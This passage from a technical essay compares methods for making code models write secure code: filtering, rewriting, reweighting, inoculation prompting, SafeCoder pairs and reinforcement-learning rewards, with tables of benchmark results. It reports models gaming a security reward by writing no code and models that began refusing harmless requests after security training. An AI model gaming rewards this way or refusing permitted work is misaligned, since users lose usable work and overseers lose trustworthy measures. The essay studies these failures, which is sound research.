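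Chopra trained no models and did not count how many of the outdated survivors lacked a fix. In a hypothetical file with 30 versions, a bug is present from the start and disappears in version 22. A corpus with the whole history has 21 flawed versions and 9 corrected ones, a conditional share of 70%. Removing exact duplicates does not change this share, because no two versions are identical. If all 30 versions fall into one group and one is kept at random, it has a 70% chance of being flawed, and that chance would be higher if the bug had lasted longer. Keeping the newest version would always select corrected code.

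Most training sets take only one version of each project, so the choice is between copies in different projects. BigCode's program for The Stack v2 can rank these copies by licence, then by stars and forks, and only then by date. Under that ranking, an unrepaired copy of libpng in a popular project would rank above a repaired one in a less popular project with the same licence.

One argument for keeping some near-duplicates is that small variations of the same code may help a model learn more robustly, as *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018) suggests. If so, a model would also learn an insecure idiom more robustly from variations of it.

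### Rewriting instead of deleting

Repairing a flawed example lowers the conditional share more than deleting it does, because the repaired version joins the secure side. If a rewriter repairs a fraction *w* of the flawed examples and spoils a fraction *v* of the secure ones, the share becomes:

```
new share = p × (1 - w) + (1 - p) × v
```

Deleting half of the flawed archive functions left 67% of the remaining examples flawed. Repairing half instead leaves 40% flawed, which is enough to make the secure form more likely than the flawed one. Repairing 90% leaves 8% flawed, compared with 29% after deleting 90%. Even if the rewriter introduced the flaw into one in twenty of the secure functions, the shares after repair would rise by only one percentage point. Repair also keeps all 1,000 examples of the task. Replacing old files with their later, fixed versions does too, but it works only where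 somebody has written the fix.

Nobody appears to have removed or rewritten flawed examples at scale for security, but Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) did so for general quality in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*. They started with about 41 million Python samples from The Stack v2, deleted the roughly one-tenth that had invalid syntax, and then deleted the third of the rest that had a Pylint score below 7 out of 10. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote the remaining samples in two rounds. The first improved names, structure, comments and error handling. The second made each sample self-contained, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial snippets into more instructive ones.

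To measure each step, the team continued training a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code. The two filters together raised its HumanEval score by one or two points, and rewriting added about 14 more. The team also tried having the large model grade the samples and deleting those with low grades, but this gained less than a point over the Pylint filter.

Data quality may not fully explain the large gain from rewriting. The rewritten code came from a model almost nine times the size of the small model trained on it, so the small model may have picked up some of the larger model's skill. Filtering removed four samples in ten and still produced a small gain, but the training run used only part of the available code, so the deletions did not shorten the run. A developer who wanted to train on every usable file would, after such filtering, have to accept a smaller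 dataset or repeat some of it.

Fujii and colleagues did not aim to improve security, and they acknowledge that insecure patterns may remain in the data. A query could come out of both rounds with a better name and a tidy comment and still be insecure. The second round might even add flaws. If the large model writes its own code to replace a missing library that handled passwords or encryption, the replacement may well be less secure.

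One side effect suggests how strongly a rewriter can shape the model trained on its output. After the first round of rewriting, the small model's score on MBPP, another set of Python problems, fell by about 10 points. The team traced the drop to function names. The large model had changed names to follow a style guide, and the small model had learned to do the same, so tests that called functions by their expected names failed. The team then stopped using MBPP, which is understandable but also somewhat convenient for them. If a habit as minor as naming passes so readily from rewriter to model, a habit of using placeholders or writing insecure code probably would too, and any insecure habit would spread through millions of samples at once.

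### Whether a model needs to see flawed code

Removing or rewriting flawed examples assumes that a model is better off without them, which may not be true. Code models also review code, and a model may need to have seen insecure code to recognise it, or even to avoid writing it.

The evidence comes from studies of offensive language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked what happens after further training or other corrections. They pretrained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25% of the data.

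More forum text made the models better at detecting toxicity, but it also made their own output more toxic, up to a share of 20%. After the team applied a remedy, however, models trained on more forum text produced less toxic output. The table gives the toxicity of the output on one benchmark, scored from 0 to 100 by an automatic rater.

| Remedy | Clean data only | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
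| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's activations away from toxic text as it writes, much as Yu and colleagues did with vulnerable code. Strong steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the model trained with forum text worsened more than the clean one. But with only weak steering, the model trained with forum text was already less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, and it predicted ordinary text better. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data was forum text. Above that, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

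Li and colleagues explain this by the way a model stores concepts. It has more concepts than dimensions, so rare concepts have to share directions. If toxicity shares a direction with something harmless, pushing the model away from one also pushes it away from the other. With more toxic examples, toxicity gets a direction more nearly its own, so it is easier to suppress without affecting other concepts. In a tiny artificial model, the team found that a pattern became less entangled with the others as its share of the data grew.

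The same might hold for insecure code, because the steering that Yu and colleagues used relies on a difference between the activations for vulnerable and secure functions, and a model never trained on vulnerable code might not show that difference. But the analogy is loose. Forum abuse differs from clean web text in vocabulary, tone and subject, while an insecure query can differ from a secure one by a few characters, and both often come from equally respectable projects. Adding more insecure queries does not obviously teach a model which ones are insecure unless something in the data marks them, and such labelling is a separate remedy.

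The experiment by Improta and colleagues is compatible both with deleting flawed code and with keeping it for early training. Their better model was trained on clean code, which seems to favour deletion, but it had first been pretrained on unfiltered code. That order is close to the recipe Li and colleagues recommend, with bad data early and a correction later.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering pretraining data for a different reason, to give openly released models safeguards that are hard to tamper with. Keeping a model ignorant makes sense for knowledge it should never use, but much less sense for SQL injection, which every competent programmer has to understand and which a model could reinvent just by knowing how to join two strings.

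In practice, a developer is unlikely to accidentally produce a model with no knowledge of the attack. A filter that catches 90% of the flawed archive functions still leaves 80 of them alongside 200 secure ones. A filter that runs only on code also doesn't remove the security advisories, textbooks and forum arguments that describe the attack, which often quote the insecure line and explain why it is dangerous.

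## Reweighting, labelling and secure counterexamples

Deleting an insecure query from the training data removes a chance to show the model what an insecure query looks like. Other methods keep the query and change what the model learns from it, usually by changing the loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. Developers can also add secure counterexamples or reward the model for writing secure code.

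### Weights, labels and penalties

Ordinary training uses the same loss for flawed code as for secure code. Reweighting multiplies it by a number that depends on quality:

```
loss = -weight × log P(code)
```

One version, reward-weighted regression, weights each example by exp(*R*/β), where *R* is the example's quality score and β controls how much the score affects the weight. If flawed code gets a tenth of the weight of secure code, ten flawed examples together influence the model as much as one secure example.

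Conditional training gives all code the same weight but puts a marker in front of each piece, one for good code and another for bad. The model learns to predict the markers along with the code:

```
loss = -log P(marker, code)
```

When somebody uses the model, the software puts the good marker at the start of the prompt. Because the marker is part of the context, how often the model writes flawed code depends on how much of the code after that marker in the training data is flawed.

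Unlikelihood training turns the penalty around for flawed code:

```
good code:    loss = -log P(token)
flawed code:  loss = -α × log(1 - P(token))
```

The second loss grows as the model gives a flawed token more probability, and α sets its strength.

The invented corpus with 1,000 archive functions, 800 of them flawed, shows how these methods should compare. The table gives the probability that a model produces the flawed form after training, assuming that the model fits its data perfectly, that there is only one secure alternative, and that the detector raises no false alarms.

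| Method | Detector catches 50% | Detector catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 80% |
| Deletion | 67% | 29% |
| A tenth of the weight | 69% | 43% |
| Labels, after the good marker | 67% | 29% |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1 | 40% | 8% |

Labelling gives the same result as deletion because every flawed function that the detector misses gets the good marker. Unlikelihood training does as well as repairing the code would, because there are only two options here and pushing the model away from the flawed one pushes it towards the secure one. Real code offers many alternatives, and this loss doesn't indicate which of them is secure.

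A flawed line and its secure version often begin with the same tokens, and unlikelihood penalises these too. With the 90% detector, 720 functions lower the probability of a shared first token and 280 raise it. The model would then write that token only 28% of the time, although all 1,000 functions contain it. Part of the drop in flawed calls would therefore come from the model writing fewer calls overall.

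### An early comparison on badly styled Python

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods with filtering on three problems, one of which was badly styled Python. The team trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 1.5 million Python files. They scored each line by the number of violations of Python's official style guide that the program pycodestyle found in it. They then used the same program to check 4,096 samples from each model.

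Filtering led to the fewest violations, followed by conditional training. Unlikelihood training improved the style only slightly, as did reward-weighted regression and a variant of it that gives more weight to code that scores better than expected.

Every method reduced the models' programming skill to some extent. On HumanEval, only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or reweighting. Unlikelihood always came last, perhaps because it penalised every token on a badly styled line, even the harmless ones. The paper's abstract says that conditional training maintains performance, which is true of the paper's English tasks but not of Python.

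Filtering reduced performance more than the other methods did on another measure of skill, how well a model predicts code written by Codex. The two measures probably give different results because Codex learned from ordinary GitHub code and writes some badly styled lines. A model that has seen few such lines will predict them poorly, but that doesn't necessarily make it worse at solving problems.

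Korbak and colleagues also trained models normally at first and used the quality scores only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. On all three problems, these models produced more unwanted output than a model trained with labels throughout. Google soon put markers on only part of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model and got good results against toxic language.

Style is easier to label than security. A checker can usually recognise an over-long line from that line alone, but a query may be insecure because of where its input came from, perhaps several functions earlier. Security labels would therefore contain more errors, and each missed flaw would train the model to treat flawed code as good.

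### Training under an instruction that asks for the flaw

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning, with an ordinary sentence as the label. Developers put an instruction that asks for the flaw in front of the flawed examples, train as usual, and leave the instruction out when they use the model:

```
training:  loss = -log P(flawed answer | instruction, request)
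in use:    the model answers from P(answer | request)
```

Suppose a model gives a flawed answer a probability of 10% by default and 90% when the instruction asks for it. The instruction lowers the loss on that answer from 2.3 to 0.1, so training on it changes the model little. Tan and colleagues offer roughly this explanation and found that only instructions describing the unwanted behaviour worked.

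In their experiment closest to training on a partly flawed corpus, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, half in Spanish and half in French. The resulting model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish training examples, the resulting model answered in French. This is what the conditional share predicts, since every example without the instruction was in French.

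The results for insecure code were less useful for security. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it express malicious views on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues repeated this with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example, and the malicious answers almost disappeared. But the model still wrote highly insecure code without the instruction, at least for requests like those in its training data. Its code on two other sets of programming tasks was also insecure, but less so.

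The team suggests that the instruction failed to prevent insecure code because it described malice. The lack of secure examples to serve as a default is a less convincing explanation, because in a further experiment a model trained with an instruction to speak Spanish still answered in English afterwards, even though every training answer was in capitalised Spanish. A more direct test would train a model on a mixed code dataset, with an instruction to write insecure code attached to the insecure half, then measure the flaws in its output without that instruction.

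A prompt can also partly undo inoculation. When the team told an inoculated model "You write secure code", it gave some malicious answers again. That could be a problem for coding assistants, whose instructions usually mention code.

### Pairs of vulnerable and fixed code

Version histories contain something better than a label, namely the same code before and after a fix. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) presents SafeCoder, a method for training on such pairs. In one of them, the only difference is the length of an encryption key:

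```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # vulnerable: the key is too short
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # fixed
```

SafeCoder compares the two versions and builds a mask for each, with a 1 for every token that differs and a 0 for the rest. On average, about 9% of the tokens differ. Training then uses three losses:

```
fixed version:       loss = -sum of mask × log P(token)
vulnerable version:  loss = -sum of mask × log(1 - P(token))
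ordinary task:       loss = -sum of log P(token)
```

The mask avoids the problem with shared tokens, because the model learns to avoid `1024` without learning to avoid `RSA.generate`. The ordinary tasks, which outnumber the security examples by 5 to 1 or 12 to 1, preserve the model's other skills.

Good pairs are rare. The team searched 145 million commits and narrowed them to 150,000 using keywords in the commit messages and limits on the size of the change. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of the projects and confirmed 1,211 fixes. Balancing the types of weakness left 465 examples. Adding an older, hand-checked dataset brought the total to 1,268, covering 25 types of weakness in six languages.

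The table compares models fine-tuned on the ordinary tasks alone with models that also received SafeCoder's training. Security is the share of programs across 60 test scenarios in which CodeQL did not find the targeted weakness.

| Model | Secure, ordinary tuning | Secure, with SafeCoder | HumanEval pass@1, ordinary | HumanEval pass@1, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
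| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

The extra security probably comes with a small loss of coding ability, although He and colleagues say there is none. Each drop on HumanEval is small enough to be chance, but all six models dropped. On MBPP, the other set of programming problems, one model got worse, one improved and four hardly changed.

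Removing the masks lowered the share of secure code by 11 to 12 percentage points in the two models tested, StarCoder-1B and Phi-2. Removing the unlikelihood loss lowered it by 5 points in StarCoder-1B and 12 in Phi-2. HumanEval scores did not fall without the masks, possibly because the ordinary tasks kept the shared tokens likely.

The security figures have two weaknesses. CodeQL both confirmed the training pairs and evaluated the output, much as Semgrep did in the filtering experiment by Improta and colleagues. The test also required only that a program parse or compile, so a program that did nothing useful could count as secure.

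### Security that comes from doing less

A better test asks how many programs both work and are secure. Papers call this joint measure FuncSec or func-sec@1, and it is the product of two shares:

```
joint score = share that work × share of those that are secure
```

Suppose that a model answers 100 requests before and after security training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 40 | 35 |
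| Works but is insecure | 40 | 15 |
| Broken, empty or refused | 20 | 50 |
| No flaw found by an analyser | 60% | 85% |
| Secure share of working programs | 50% | 70% |
| **Joint score** | **40%** | **35%** |

Here the analyser flags exactly the working programs that are insecure. Both measures of security rise sharply, but the user gets fewer usable programs. A model that refused every request would get a perfect analyser score and a joint score of zero.

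Later teams found this pattern when they trained other models with SafeCoder. The figures for the 14-billion-parameter model come from *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) and the others from *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026). CodeLMSec tests only security, and CWEval gives the joint score.

| Model | CodeLMSec, before | CodeLMSec, SafeCoder | CWEval, before | CWEval, SafeCoder |
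|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.6% | 97.9% | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 75.9% | 87.2% | 28.9% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 73.4% | 76.7% | 21.2% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 57.4% | 60.4% | 25.0% | 23.1% |

In every case, security rose and the joint score fell. The 14-billion-parameter model also began to refuse harmless requests. The share it answered of one set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't fell from 87% to 23%. Its pass@1 on a stricter version of HumanEval fell from 79.9% to 48.8%.

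These comparisons are somewhat unfair to SafeCoder, because both teams were promoting rival methods and started from models that had already been instruction-tuned. He and colleagues designed SafeCoder for use during instruction tuning and say that it does not cover models that have finished that stage. Quan and colleagues also tested a CodeLlama model that SafeCoder's developers had trained. Its joint score in C and C++ was 8.4%, compared with 13.5% for the standard instruction-tuned CodeLlama, but the two models also differ in their ordinary fine-tuning.

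### Whole files, functions, blocks or lines

SafeCoder uses masks to focus training on a few tokens. In *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler way to focus it, showing the model less of the surrounding code. They collected 4,900 commits that fixed vulnerabilities in C and C++ code and made four datasets from them, one each for the changed files, functions, blocks and lines. They trained the models only to predict this code, without an unlikelihood loss.

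The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen2 and CodeLlama using two methods that train only a small number of added parameters. The table pools the published counts across models, methods and languages. Each row covers 6,240 programs, and the first row counts the original models' results twice to reach the same total.

| Training examples | Compiled | Secure share of compiled programs | Compiled and secure |
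|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 59.5% | 51.9% |
| Files | 83.9% | 60.0% | 50.3% |
| Functions | 80.9% | 61.0% | 49.4% |
| Blocks | 83.3% | 61.7% | 51.4% |
| Lines | 81.2% | 59.7% | 48.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that functions and blocks work best, which holds for the secure share of programs that compile. But fine-tuning made the models write more programs that don't compile. The secure share rose in 23 of the 32 combinations of model, method, dataset and language, while the number of secure programs rose in only 10. In the most striking case, the secure share of CodeLlama's C++ programs rose from 59.7% to 65.1%, but the number of secure programs fell from 384 to 343 out of 780.

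Most of the programs the team examined failed to compile because of errors such as using names the program never defines. Code taken from real projects often uses names defined elsewhere, and the models may have learned to use names without defining them.

The team also reports no loss of programming skill, although with one of the methods CodeGen2's pass@1 on a C++ version of HumanEval fell from 9.9% to between 7.1% and 9.1%. It tested each problem separately for a significant difference, with only ten attempts per model, too few to detect a modest loss.

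### Rewarding secure code

Some newer methods use reinforcement learning to reward secure code. PurpCode, built by Liu and colleagues, first teaches a model to reason about security rules. For example, it trains the model to answer a request to load a YAML file by reasoning that untrusted input is dangerous and choosing `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. In the settings task described earlier, Kimi-K3 made the Java equivalent of the mistake of using `yaml.load`.

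In the second stage, the model writes several answers to each request, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. At first, secure answers earned 1 and insecure ones 0, and the models found that writing no code always counted as secure. The team changed the reward:

```
code that passes the security check:  1
no code:                              0.8
code that fails the check:            0
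```

This doesn't fully remove the incentive to refuse. If a group of answers contains one secure program, one refusal and two insecure programs, the average reward is 0.45. The refusal's reward is above that average, so training makes the refusal more likely, as well as the secure program. PurpCode therefore mixes in harmless security questions that the model must answer and programming problems that come with tests. This seems to have worked, since the trained model refused fewer harmless requests than the original did.

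A single reward for a whole program gives little information about which part of it was secure. Quan and colleagues developed SRCode, which adds rewards for individual tokens:

```
token reward = ordinary reward
             + α      if the token belongs to a secure construct
             - G / L  if the program has a vulnerability
```

A larger teacher model finds the secure constructs and the vulnerabilities. *G* depends on the number and severity of the vulnerabilities, and *L* is the program's length in tokens. The bonus goes only to the relevant tokens, but the penalty applies equally to every token in the program, including harmless ones, so the scheme locates secure code more precisely than vulnerable code.

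*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) does roughly the reverse of inoculation prompting, without reinforcement learning. A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, receives a programming task and a detailed instruction to list possible weaknesses, draft the code and revise it. The target model then trains on the task, the teacher's reasoning and the final program, but not the instruction, so it learns to reason about security without being asked. The team used 1,327 ordinary programming tasks that another model had classified as relevant to security, and the whole process cost less than $100 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

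The table shows one model for each method. All the joint scores come from CWEval, but PurpCode's covers only Python and SRCode's covers only C and C++, so the scores can't be compared between rows.

| Method and model | Joint score, before | Joint score, after | Ordinary programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| PurpCode, Qwen2.5-14B | 48.0% | 52.0% | HumanEval+ 79.9% to 82.4%, MBPP+ 68.5% to 66.4% |
| SRCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.9% | 38.5% | HumanEval Pro 65.9% to 69.5%, MBPP Pro unchanged at 64.8% |
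| SecPI, QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 62.2% | LiveCodeBench, from -6.8 to +2 points across four models |

PurpCode's gain is the least certain. The published Python scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests a test with 25 tasks, so the improvement probably comes from a single task. On CodeLMSec, which doesn't check whether programs work, the same model's score rose from 39.6% to 98.4%.

SRCode's gain is larger but is also measured on few tasks. Nearly all of its C and C++ scores match a whole number of tasks out of 52, so the 9.6-point rise would be five tasks. Without the token rewards, the model scored 30.8% after both stages of training, below the 32.7% it scored after supervised fine-tuning alone. The two other models trained with SRCode also improved, by what would be one task and four tasks.

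The results for SecPI are probably the strongest, because all four models improved on two benchmarks that test the running program with attacks. Wang and colleagues also found that asking for secure code lowered o3's score on ordinary contest problems by 6.2 points, so training a model to write secure code by default may not reduce its performance any more than asking for it each time.

But on BaxBench, where models write whole server applications, SecPI mostly improved security alone. The secure share of working programs rose by 23.3 points on average, and the joint score by only 2.3. The joint score is the share of programs that work multiplied by the secure share of those, so fewer programs must have worked after training, unless less than about a tenth worked before.

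### Weaknesses absent from the training examples

A method that only teaches a model to replace `1024` with `2048` should do little for SQL injection. He and colleagues tested SafeCoder on types of weakness that were not in its training set:

| Model | Secure, ordinary tuning | Change in points | Secure, with SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | +9.7 | 67.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | +1.1 | 50.4% |
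| Phi-2-2.7B | 63.3% | -0.5 | 62.8% |
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | -4.0 | 57.4% |

Only Mistral clearly improved, which suggests that most of SafeCoder's gain came from particular secure forms rather than a general preference for secure code.

Training on reasoning may transfer better, because a list of possible weaknesses can lead a model to use knowledge from pretraining that it would otherwise leave unused. Wang and colleagues trained QwQ 32B only on tasks with injection weaknesses and tested it on memory errors, then did the reverse. Both reported scores rose in both tests, but the sizes of the gains are unclear. For injection training, the published table gives a joint score of 73.3% and lists 51.3% of working programs as secure. The joint score cannot exceed the secure share of working programs, so the labels or the numbers must be wrong.

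Transfer between languages looks better supported. After SecPI's four models were trained on Python alone, their joint scores on other languages rose by 4.5 to 14 points. Liu and colleagues also report more secure code in languages such as Java and Rust after training on Python, but only according to a static analyser.

### How many counterexamples a common idiom needs

If counterexamples worked only by changing the conditional share, developers would need a lot of them. Adding *n* secure examples to *N* existing ones, of which a share *p* are flawed, gives:

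```
new share = p × N / (N + n)
```

Adding more than 600 secure functions to the 1,000 archive functions would make the secure form more common than the flawed form, and adding 7,000 would bring the flawed share down to 10%. A real pretraining corpus might contain many thousands of flawed examples of a common idiom.

SafeCoder used far fewer examples, about 1,140 for 25 types of weakness, or roughly 46 each, yet the average share of secure code rose from 65% to 91%. So few examples could hardly outnumber the insecure code from pretraining. They probably have more influence because they come last in training, the loss focuses on the tokens that matter for security, and the model sees many of them repeatedly. In the *Hubble* experiments, models also remembered text better when they saw it later in training.

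Repetition seems to improve security up to a point. When a combination of weakness and language had fewer than *k* examples, He and colleagues duplicated them until there were at least *k*. Security improved as *k* rose to 20 and changed little after that. Because the added examples were copies, the result doesn't show whether 20 different examples would be enough, or how many a more common idiom would need.

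Li and colleagues varied the number of different examples, using between 100 and 507 commits that fixed memory-handling errors. With one of the fine-tuning methods, the share of CodeGen2's compiled C programs that were secure rose from 62.5% to 79.2%, but the share for C++ fell from 81.2% to 62.5%. Each figure is based on about 60 to 80 programs, so random error could be ten points or more in either direction. The other combinations show no steady trend either.

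They also looked for specific secure patterns in their full dataset. In one test, the model had to write a function that returns an item from a list, which is safe only if the function checks the item's position first. The dataset had 88 snippets with a similar check. After fine-tuning, CodeGen2 wrote secure code in 19 of 30 attempts, compared with 16 before, a difference that could easily be chance. Eighty-eight counterexamples scattered among thousands of other files may therefore improve security much less than a few dozen pairs with masks.

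None of these teams measured how common the insecure idiom was in the original model's pretraining data, so their results can't show whether a more common idiom needs more counterexamples. Researchers could test this by extending the experiment proposed earlier, which trains small models on different shares of insecure database lookups. They would fine-tune copies of each model on 10, 100 or 1,000 pairs and measure the joint score at every step, since a model that had stopped writing database queries would otherwise seem to have become secure.
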